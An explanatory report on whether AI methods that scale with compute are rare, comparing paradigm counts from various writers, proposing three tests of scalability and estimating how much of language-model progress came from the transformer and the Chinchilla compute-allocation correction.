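# How rare are AI methods that scale? Counts over a decade, fifty years and a millennium, and what they say about the next one

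## What does it mean for an AI method to scale, and who says such methods are rare?

An AI method scales if its results keep improving, predictably and across many tasks, as its users give it far more computing power and data. Most methods improve for a while and then level off, after which extra hardware helps very little. The systems that people now use to write text and code, such as ChatGPT and Claude, come from a small family of methods that have kept improving through enormous increases in computing power. Some researchers and investors believe that very few such methods exist. If they are right, and if today's methods stop improving before AI can match people at most intellectual work, the pace of progress will depend on how soon somebody finds another method that scales.

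### Networks, compute and the scaling law

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes a transformed result to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. A program feeds the network some data, measures the error in the output, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, makes the changes and repeats. This procedure is called gradient descent.

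Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token (a word or a piece of one). A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 120 billion billion FLOP. Most of these tokens are used in pre-training, the first and broadest stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a vast body of text. Nearly all of today's language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

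A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and compute. The simplest version uses compute alone:

L = a × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, which measures prediction error, C is the compute, and a and α are constants that researchers estimate by training a series of small models. The philosopher Toby Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that, in one famous case, every halving of the error takes about a million times more compute, which corresponds to an α of about 0.05. If a small model starts with a loss of 6, ten times the compute lowers the loss to about 5.3, a thousand times to about 4.2, and a million times to about 3.

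Ord regards this as a rather bad relationship, and in terms of cost it is. But loss is logarithmic, so reducing it from 6 to 3 raises the probability the model typically gives the correct next token from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 20. Fuller versions of the law have separate terms for parameters and data, plus a constant minimum loss because some of what people write is unpredictable.

The formula was valuable more for its reliability than for its slope. A laboratory could fit the curve on cheap training runs and estimate roughly what an expensive one would achieve. OpenAI went from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion, partly on that basis. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s expected progress to come from changes in architecture (the layout of the network). Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires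 Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that C is best read as logical compute, the calculation the method calls for, whatever machine carries it out. On this reading, the formula's diminishing returns mean that each further gain takes more chips, energy and money, and progress continues only while better hardware and software keep those affordable.

People also use the word "scaling" for much more than the law. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) notes that clear laws exist only for how a model's loss on a fixed kind of data depends on the model's size and the amount of that data used in training. Lower loss usually brings better performance on the tasks people care about, but the formula does not guarantee it. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that now follows pre-training, plainly improves with more compute, but there is no widely accepted public law for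 it yet.

### Methods that level off

Hand-written rules are the classic contrast to methods that scale. The AI news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes a case from the 1970s in which researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The program left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. A faster computer could run the rules sooner, but only more hours from more experts could add to them. Factories can keep making chips, but Inverted Passion's *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled* points out that the supply of human brains is limited to roughly 8 billion, with serious problems of coordination.

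Human insight can also enter a learning system, as assumptions that its designers build into the network, and the same thing tends to happen. Albanie, in *Reflections on 2025*, recalls spending months at Oxford on carefully handcrafted designs of this sort. In early 2021 a simple system with radically more pre-training compute beat them. (Albanie then discovered that Hans Moravec had written an essay on the role of raw computing power in intelligence in 1976.)

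So learning from data is not enough. Beren gives five conditions that a method has to meet, all at the same time:

1. The training objective must reward ever closer modelling of the data, with no easy way to satisfy it early. Next-token prediction does this. Sorting pictures into categories often needs only a small part of the information in them.
2. The data must go on offering patterns that are harder and rarer but still learnable. If they are too simple, the model exhausts them; if they are mostly noise, it finds nothing more to learn.
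3. The architecture must be able to represent those patterns, and must stay numerically stable as it grows, so that signals neither explode nor fade away between layers.
4. The optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters, must keep making progress in very large networks. Plain gradient descent generally does not, and in Beren's account large-scale training became possible only with Adam, a later optimizer.
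5. The hardware and software must be able to run the whole thing across many machines.

Beren writes, "Scaling is not an operation but a regime." Researchers who made a model bigger before all five pieces were in place would usually have seen disappointing results, and would have had little reason to blame the optimizer rather than the idea. This explains how a field could take so long to find something that sounds obvious. An old method's failure to scale is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it looks.

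### The rarity claim

The strongest claim that scalable methods are rare comes from 8VC, a venture capital firm. Its *Scalable AI Architectures* (2024) named exactly two designs that scale to the limits of the available data and compute: transformers and diffusion, a technique that generates images by learning to remove noise from them. 8VC contrasted these with decades of research and "countless architectures" that do not scale, with inspirations ranging from physics to the mating habits of fruit flies. It called the idea that every architecture scales with enough optimization a myth.

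8VC's evidence supports a much narrower claim than the one it makes. It relies on two studies of scaling laws. It reads the first, from 2020, as showing that the LSTM (an older network that processes text one token at a time) levels off at about 10 million parameters. The second, from 2022, compared ten architectures, and 8VC reports that five that were not transformers levelled off well before 1 billion. Together these are half a dozen documented failures, all in designs that had been tuned far less than the transformer. The two successes, the transformer and diffusion, are also not quite the same kind of thing, since Beren treats diffusion as a training objective rather than an architecture. 8VC admitted that it chose simplicity over accuracy, and said that scaling laws are less well understood than many people believe.

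Still, weaker versions of the claim have support from people with very different expectations. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic and expects extremely fast progress, still believes in the same seven ingredients as in 2017. One of them is "an objective function that scales", which suggests that most objectives don't. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is betting that there is another architecture to find that would be as large an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs. Marcus reads this as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, but taken literally, it is a prediction that there is at least one more method that scales.

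How much it matters whether scalable methods are rare depends on whether the present ones are enough to reach human-level AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%, Transformer reports, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is sure that scaling language models will not reach human level. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Stanford study that finds scaling is already running into limits. But Transformer's survey of the sceptics found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working any time soon. If scaling present methods is enough, the scarcity of alternatives is only of historical interest. If big ideas are still missing, the date of human-level AI depends on when someone discovers them and how long they take to exploit.

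Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that a new paradigm (a general approach that most of a field builds on for years) could come soon, and uses the dates of earlier ones to estimate how soon. It responds to sceptics, who often treat the need for a new paradigm as proof that human-level AI is far away.

That is a base-rate argument. A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, which a forecaster uses as a starting estimate for the future. The reference class is the set of past cases that supplies the rate, and the choice of class can determine the answer. For example, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether progress might jump suddenly near AGI, starting from how often other technologies had jumped. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual term for AI at human level across the board.)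 It counts jumps in measures that were already moving, which were rare. It excludes a measure's first rise from zero, such as the number of Xootr scooters in the world on the first day of production, because that happens once for every measure that starts at zero. In a related discussion, *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one participant had drawn up a separate sample of 50 technologies and found a rate of big discontinuities much higher than the 5% that others kept citing. For AI methods, the reference class depends on a list of breakthroughs, and no two authors quite agree on that list.

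### Sutskever's ages and Karpathy's shifts

In two interviews from late 2025, experienced researchers interpret the same history differently. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that turned the field towards deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), and later co-founded OpenAI. Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research, in which people tinkered and looked for interesting results, and roughly 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Everyone scaled pre-training, which he calls "a particular scaling recipe" because developers could train a network sized to suit their compute and data, then increase all three to get better results. He says companies loved this recipe because it was a low-risk way to invest, whereas they couldn't be confident that a research team told to find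 a new idea would find one.

Sutskever believes this recipe is nearing its limits. Text is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Companies have moved on to reinforcement learning, which can use a great deal of compute, but he hesitates to call that scaling and asks whether it is the most productive use of the compute. He expects current methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out". In his view, the field is back in an age of research, now with big computers and more companies than ideas. He expects a system that learns as well as a person does in 5 to 20 years.

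Sutskever has a stake in this. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach, and it makes the same case to investors that he made to Patel. An early stall also looks less likely than it did a year ago. Patel now predicts that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. But Sutskever's periods can be useful even if his forecast fails. AlexNet and the transformer both date from his age of research, and the age of scaling was mostly spent exploiting what researchers had found.

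A month earlier, in *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel had asked another early member of OpenAI about this history and got a more relaxed answer. Karpathy said AI has gone through several "seismic shifts" in which the entire field suddenly looked different. He has lived through two or three and expects more, because "they come with almost surprising regularity". The first was AlexNet, after which everyone trained neural networks, one for each task. The second was the first round of agents, programs that act and collect rewards, which began with Atari games in about 2013. The most recent was the turn to large language models.

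Two or three events are too few to establish a regular rhythm, and their spacing does not suggest one. By Karpathy's dates, the first gap is about a year and the next, up to GPT-3, is about seven. Karpathy also calls the Atari period a misstep, because researchers spent years on games when, as he now sees it, they first needed the broad knowledge that a language model supplies. A shift in what the field works on is therefore not the same as the arrival of a method that scales, and counting shifts will give a higher number.

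He also expects less change over the next ten years than the word "seismic" implies. He predicts giant neural networks, still trained by gradient descent, with gains spread about evenly across data, hardware, software and algorithms. He bases this partly on rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network for recognising handwritten digits. Applying algorithms from the following 33 years halved its error, but reducing it further took ten times the data and much longer training.

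### Three questions inside one claim

"Scalable methods are rare" can mean that few exist, that they are hard to find, or that they turn up at unpredictable times. People switch between these meanings, though the evidence for each is different.

The historical record is poor evidence of how many scalable methods are possible, because it contains only what people tried. Beren suspects that the transformer is perhaps the first member of a wide class of architectures that would all scale, and one of the simplest. On that view, scalable methods may be common, and it took until 2017 to find one because the other conditions had to be met first. 8VC counts two in the same record, and the shape of a scaling curve can't show which view is right.

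How hard it is to find a method that scales depends on how many such methods exist, how much effort goes into the search, and how much each test costs. Tests have often needed little hardware. Sutskever points out that AlexNet ran on two graphics processors (GPUs) and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. 8VC estimated that a trial run at 1 billion parameters costs $2,000, which is cheap enough to screen dozens of candidates. But small tests can mislead. Beren warns that some faults do no visible harm in a small model and ruin a large one. Patel raised a related objection with Sutskever. He said the transformer convinced people only as it was shown to work at higher and higher levels of compute, and asked how a small company would know which of its fifty ideas was the next transformer.

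Researchers may also have searched narrowly. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) describes a preprint by Beichen Lu, James Evans and colleagues on computer-science research from 1990 to 2025. The preprint suggests that major breakthroughs lead researchers to focus on the winning approach and study a narrower range of ideas. Popular AI rightly treats this as a hypothesis about how scientists behave, not as evidence about whether transformers have reached a ceiling. If the hypothesis holds, part of the apparent scarcity of methods that scale comes from researchers having stopped looking for them.

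Timing is also separate from the average rate. Suppose five scalable methods had appeared in fifty years. The average is one a decade whether they came at even intervals or four of them came in the last fifteen years, but the difference matters a lot to a forecaster. If methods come at even intervals, then after nine years without a new one, the next is nearly due. If they arrive independently at a constant average rate, which is called a Poisson process, those nine years don't change the forecast, and the expected wait is still ten years.

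## What counts as one paradigm?

Estimating how often paradigms arrive requires a list of them, and the length of that list depends mostly on how large a change must be to count. Writers who broadly agree about the history of AI have arrived at counts of one, two, four and six.

### One, two, four or six

The programmer Bram Cohen gives the shortest list in *There's Only One Idea In AI*. In early networks, the error signal that guides training shrank as it passed back through each layer, so networks of more than about two layers barely learned. The one idea Cohen counts is to put a simple function in each layer that stops the signal from fading. He thinks somebody could have published it in 1995 and advanced the field by decades. That seems optimistic, because making deep networks trainable meets only part of one of Beren's five conditions for scaling.

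In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton counts only two methods that seem to "scale arbitrarily": search and learning. Looking back over 70 years of AI, he finds that systems built on human knowledge kept levelling off and losing to cruder methods that used far more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

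Search and learning are very broad classes of method, though. The statistical speech recognisers of the 1970s belonged to the learning class, but deep learning later overtook them too. So a method can level off even if it belongs to a class that scales. Sutton's list also doesn't help with timing, because AI researchers were already using both search and learning in the 1950s.

The AI researcher Jack Morris counts four breakthroughs in a 2025 essay, which Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI*. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lists six landmarks that led to today's language models. The last two are human feedback, which means training a model on people's judgements of its answers, and test-time reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, using more compute for each question. The table compares the lists and shows which class from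 Sutton's essay each change would fall into.

| Change | Astral Codex Ten | Freethink | Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1950s | not listed | learning |
| Networks with several layers | 1967 | not listed | learning |
| Deep learning | 2010 | 2012, from labelled images | learning |
| Transformers and language models | 2017 | 2017, from web text | learning |
| Human feedback | 2022 | 2022, from people's ratings | learning |
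| Reasoning | 2024 | 2024, from automatic checkers | learning, arguably search as well |

Some of these dates are debatable. Alexander dates deep learning two years earlier than Morris does. Both date human feedback to 2022, when it first produced successful chatbots, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2017 paper for the method. Dating a method by its first publication instead of its first success can therefore move it by five years.

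### New ideas or new data?

Morris thinks his own four entries were hardly new ideas. The measure of error that language models minimise goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Policy gradients, the mathematics behind both human-feedback and reasoning training, date from 1992. In his view, each breakthrough came when researchers first used a new source of data at scale. AlexNet used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Transformers used the text of the web, human-feedback training used people's ratings, and reasoning training used "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. He suggests that without the transformer, researchers might have used LSTMs or some other model that learned much the same from the web. He expects the next breakthrough to come from video or robots rather than a new kind of network.

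His main evidence is a project that spent about a year adapting a state-space model, which carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every word. The resulting model was roughly as good as a transformer trained on the same data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger support. It compares loss on general text with loss on test tasks for more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially, but switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, a state-space model, hardly shifted it. So if two models learn from the same data and reach the same training loss, they should do about equally well on the tasks.

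But the amount of compute a model needs to reach that loss depends heavily on its architecture. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs and transformers on web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Researchers call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain of the better method. So Morris is about half right. The data largely determine how well a model with a given loss performs on real tasks, but the architecture affects how much compute it takes to reach that loss. If the field had stayed with LSTMs, its models would have learned much less from the web with the same compute.

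### Family trees and revolutions

Alexander pictures the history of AI as an evolutionary tree, on which Claude Opus 4.7 shares a recent common ancestor with every other chatbot and a very distant one with the other descendants of the multilayer network. If AGI needs a new paradigm, he wants to know how far back it will branch off. Yann LeCun would branch off at language models but stay within deep learning. Gary Marcus would combine deep learning with something else, which puts the split further back. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. A new paradigm can therefore be a larger or smaller change, and Alexander estimates a separate waiting time for each size.

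The word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who meant something more drastic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used it narrowly for an exemplar, a solved problem so impressive that other scientists model their own work on it. He also used it more broadly for everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments and values. A guide from Routledge distinguishes three senses and notes that Kuhn was writing about the natural sciences, which he thought developed in a pattern that other fields lacked.

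In Kuhn's account, scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a paradigm. They ignore awkward results or explain them away until enough serious ones pile up to cause a crisis. The crisis ends in a revolution if a rival paradigm replaces the old one. The new paradigm may fail to explain some things the old one explained, and scientists may change their standards for judging a theory. Many people in the seventeenth century thought Newton's theory of gravity was poor because it had no mechanism to carry the force across empty space. When Coulomb later proposed a law of electrical attraction, its resemblance to Newton's equation counted in its favour.

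Little of this happened at Alexander's later branching points, where each step kept most of what came before. A transformer is still a deep neural network, and a reasoning model is usually a transformer that has first been through pre-training and training on human feedback. The transformer also won on benchmarks that LSTM researchers already accepted. In Kuhn's broad sense, most of the six landmarks are ordinary progress within one paradigm. AlexNet and the transformer fit his narrow sense of a paradigm much better, because each gave other researchers new problems, methods for tackling them and a standard for judging their own work.

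The nearest thing to a Kuhnian revolution in AI is the change Sutton describes, from building in human knowledge to learning from data. Vision researchers discarded years of work on edges and geometric shapes. After Kasparov's defeat, many computer-chess specialists objected that people didn't play by brute-force search. They were disputing what should count as success, much as Kuhn would expect. But this change took decades and reached different fields at different times, so a forecaster can count it only as one event with no clear date.

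### Three tests

Neither the tree nor Kuhn's theory says how large a change must be to count. From here on, a method counts as scalable if it passes three tests:

1. Its results improve predictably over at least three orders of magnitude of compute, which is a factor of 1,000.
2. It works on several kinds of task without redesign. Retraining on new data is fine.
3. Its lead survives when rivals get equal compute.

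The thresholds are a choice, and different ones would give different counts. The first test emphasizes range because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, the original scaling law for language models was influential for holding over many orders of magnitude. Over a factor of ten, almost any smooth curve looks like a power law. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), the fitted constants of the compute law became stable over the last 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude, so requiring three orders leaves a small margin. Requiring five would rule out many recent methods only because nobody had yet paid for the experiments.

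The second test excludes methods that use enormous amounts of compute to do one thing. Deep search with special hardware was enough for chess in 1997, but Go took another 20 years and needed learning by self-play as well.

The third test is needed because newer methods usually run on bigger computers, so they can look better than old ones even when all of the improvement comes from the hardware. The LSTM shows why the first test isn't enough. 8VC reported that LSTMs level off at about 10 million parameters, but Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million and could still fit a power law to the results. The LSTMs kept improving, but more slowly than transformers did.

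Comparing two methods at equal compute is fair only if both are tuned with equal care. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs and accept that better settings might narrow the gap. Something similar happened with optimizers. Researchers long believed that plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, but later work nearly closed the gap by choosing the right settings. (This also weakens Beren's claim that large-scale training had to wait for Adam.) Any verdict on the third test is therefore provisional, since better tuning could change it.

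### Mixture-of-experts

An ordinary, or dense, transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of the network with many smaller subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers can then add parameters without adding much computation per token.

Tian, Chen and colleagues trained over 300 models to measure how much compute this saves in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They found that the advantage over dense models grew with the training budget. Their main experiments covered about 2.5 orders of magnitude, just short of the first test's threshold. But they also used the results to predict a saving of more than sevenfold at 10 billion trillion FLOP, and trained a larger pair of models to check. A mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token matched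 a dense model with 6.1 billion after both trained on the same trillion tokens. With that pair included, the method narrowly passes the test.

Other researchers agree that mixture-of-experts models have a lead over dense ones, but not that the lead grows with scale. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021), Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues found that their models matched dense ones with about a quarter of the compute at modest budgets, and that the gap narrowed at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of two, taken from the literature. The disagreement is over whether extra experts change the exponent of the scaling law or only its constants, a distinction made in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026). Tian's team tuned the training settings separately for each budget, which may be why their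 result is more favourable. Mixture-of-experts models keep a lead at equal compute in all three accounts, so the method passes the third test.

It passes the second easily. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) says that the method was first used in language models in 2017, as a layer between LSTMs, and in transformers soon afterwards. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) applies it to diffusion language models and traces mixture-of-experts back to 1991. The method doesn't fit Alexander's tree well, because it has spread across several branches.

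Mixture-of-experts passes all three tests, but hardly anyone would call it a paradigm. The tests can show that a method scales without showing that it is a separate method. Mixture-of-experts needs a host network and leaves the training objective and the data unchanged, so this report counts it as part of the transformer. A separate entry would be defensible, but many other improvements to the transformer would then have a claim to one too.

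### Human feedback

To train a language model on human feedback, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then learns by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

This works on many kinds of task, so it passes the second test, but it does badly on the first. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models of 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. Performance improved a lot early in training, but more data then brought only marginal gains. Generating four answers to each prompt instead of one helped considerably, but going up to 16 added much less.

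Aouad and colleagues derived a formula for the gain in the quality of answers:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K limits how far training may move the model from its starting point. If K is set too high, quality can fall, because training starts to favor answers that the reward model overrates. If K is not the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion. The predicted dependence on M closely matched experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, although these used a large reward model in place of human judges.

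Some evidence points the other way. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), the reward model's loss fell as a clean power law in compute. But a better reward model doesn't guarantee a much better language model. When Hou's team used a larger reward model, the language model trained with it improved only modestly. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a larger share of newly collected training data made overall performance worse.

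Training on human feedback brings predictable gains, but they come so slowly that it fails the first test for practical purposes. It also fails the third if the alternative use of the compute is more pre-training, which Hou and colleagues found scales more efficiently. Human feedback is important because even a small amount of it can do a lot, as when it helped turn text predictors into chatbots.

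### A new dataset with no new algorithm

ImageNet fails the first and third tests, although by Morris's argument it deserves an entry as much as AlexNet does. It fails the first because a model eventually learns what it can from a fixed dataset, and more compute then stops helping. It fails the third because rivals can train on the same data, and the lead then disappears. Better data can still help a lot. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in compute efficiency, while the creators of one new dataset claimed a tenfold gain, which is more than most changes to the transformer have achieved.

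A new dataset therefore counts as an ingredient, not a method. A new source of data does count as a method when it comes with a new way of learning from it. The clearest example is automatic checkers, which existed long before 2024 but became a major source of training data only when developers combined them with reinforcement learning.

### The coarse count and the fine count

The coarse count includes only changes that pass all three tests and that most of the field then builds on. Deep learning and the transformer are the standard examples. The fine count adds two later training stages that most leading models now go through. One is training on human feedback. The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind reasoning models, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks whose results can be checked.

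The fine count is looser, since it includes human feedback despite the failed tests. It covers major steps in how developers build models, and some of those steps may not scale. It is still unclear whether reasoning training scales. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which performance followed an S-curve, rising with compute and then flattening at a ceiling. Its own experiments used too little compute to show where that ceiling is.

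Which count a forecaster should use depends on what they think AI is missing. LeCun and Marcus believe it needs something at least as different as the transformer was, so the coarse count fits their view. The fine count is better for someone who thinks one more training stage on top of present models would be enough.

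## How much of AI progress comes from a few methods that scale?

A count of methods gives each one the same weight, whether it made training twice as efficient or 200 times as efficient. To find out whether AI progress depends on a few methods, researchers have tried to measure how much each one contributed. Nearly all of this work concerns pre-training. Two changes seem to account for most of the pre-training gains between 2012 and 2023, and both helped much more with large amounts of compute than with small ones.

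### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of a new method's improvement is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs only 2 × 10^19. The new method has a gain of 5, because the old one needs five times as much compute to match it. A laboratory that adopts the new method can train an equally good model with a fifth of the compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would have taken five times as much with the old method.

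The gain may not stay at 5 as budgets grow. Suppose the old method's loss falls in proportion to C^(−α) and the new one's in proportion to C^(−β), after subtracting the minimum loss. Then

gain ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

where C is the compute the old method uses. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If α is 0.06 and β is 0.09, the gain grows with the cube root of compute. A method with a gain of 5 at 10^18 FLOP would then have a gain of 50 at 10^21 and 500 at 10^24, although nobody had improved it in the meantime. Researchers call such an improvement scale-dependent.

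The measure breaks down if the old method can't reach the new one's results at any budget, because the ratio then has no value.

### The eight-month halving

The best-known estimate of overall progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which the passage of time makes every model count as larger than it is:

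effective size = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year and g is the rate of progress. The formula for the amount of training data has the same form. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is about a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. Growth in compute still contributed more to the models' improvement than better algorithms did.

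The formula assumes that progress is a smooth function of time, as if researchers constantly found improvements of similar value. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents could differ or change, and these predicted held-out results almost as well, so their data couldn't distinguish a stream of small improvements from a few that became more valuable as budgets grew.

The laboratories with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and methods statistically. Ho later acknowledged, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

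### Taking the transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small transformer, removing or replacing one part at a time to see how much it mattered. The parts included the optimizer, the way the network encodes each word's position, and the rescaling of signals between layers. Most of the changes had a gain of less than 2. Replacing plain gradient descent with a version of Adam gave a gain of 1.67, and the choice between three popular schedules for the learning rate (the size of each training step) made a difference of less than 5%.

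The improvements also produced a smaller gain together than their individual gains implied. Multiplied together, the individual gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale, but the measured figure was 7.9. The team judged that published improvements it hadn't tested could add less than another factor of ten. That puts the total efficiency gain below 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated.

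Most of the missing progress appeared when the researchers varied the scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that in the first version of the study, the transformer's lead over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 28-fold at 10^17. The revised version extends the trend to a gain of about 77-fold at typical 2017 compute budgets. The team also trained a "retro" transformer without four of the main refinements made after 2017. At every scale, it needed more compute to match the modern transformer's performance, but it improved with compute at almost the same rate.

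### The Chinchilla correction

The other large gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers use most of any increase in compute to train a larger model. Under their rule, developers with ten times as much compute would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and demonstrated it with a model called Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 rule to the small size of Kaplan's models, the omission of some parameters from the count and an unsuitable training setting.

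The formulas in the study by Gundlach and colleagues show how far apart the two rules are. With 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Switching rules saves almost nothing at 10^19 FLOP, but the gain is 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 7 at 10^23. (This assumes that developers really followed Kaplan's rule, and for many models nobody outside the laboratory knows.)

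*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a plausible reason why the mistake lasted two years. The mistake did little harm until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. The correction is a better way to use the transformer, so it doesn't count as a new method under the three tests. It became valuable because the transformer was already scaling.

The table shows the product of these gains, starting from the LSTM. The compute levels follow the trend for notable models, which is lower than the compute used by the very largest models.

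| Change | Revised version, at 2023 compute | First version, at 2025 compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's rule | 352 | 846 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | nearly 10 |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | about 2.6 | about 2.5 |
| Total | 3,360 | 21,400 |

Because the gains multiply, it is fair to divide the credit in proportion to the logarithms of the gains. On that basis, the transformer accounts for about 72% of the progress up to 2023 and the Chinchilla correction for 16%, or 88% together.

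These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI objected that the first version extended its curves to 10^23 FLOP, although it included no LSTM trained beyond 10^17 and no transformer trained beyond 10^18. At that distance, a small error in a slope produces a large error in the totals. The revision cut the total for 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360. But the share due to the two large changes barely moved, from 89% to 88%, so the finding that most of the gains came from two changes is more reliable than the estimate of how large the gains were.

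### What would have happened at fixed compute

The first version's estimate of 21,400-fold progress from 2017 to 2025 assumes that budgets grew as they actually did. Forethought compares this with a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so a forecaster who left it out would see much less progress. Since the revision lowered the estimates for 2023, both numbers may be too high, but the difference between them is probably real.

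So an algorithm can appear to improve for years without changing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which the transformer's gain over the LSTM was N in 2018 and 10N at the larger compute budgets of 2025. Even if nobody had changed the algorithm in those seven years, the method Ho's team used would have recorded an extra tenfold improvement.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. In the first version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but compared with ordinary transformers, the gain stays at a factor of 2 and the growth rate is zero. Steady exponential growth in past efficiency is therefore poor evidence that researchers will keep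 finding new methods at the same pace.

Economists have started to adjust their models for this dependence on scale. The standard approach multiplies algorithm quality by training compute to get capability, so better algorithms always help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that this is wrong for AI so far, because past improvements have largely favoured large scales. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little compute to take advantage of them.

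### A third scale-dependent change?

The count of two large changes depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts gives a constant gain of 2. Tian's team found that the gain grows with compute. Forethought points to a second set of experiments in which the gain also grows but is much larger, about 20 at only 10^20 FLOP, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

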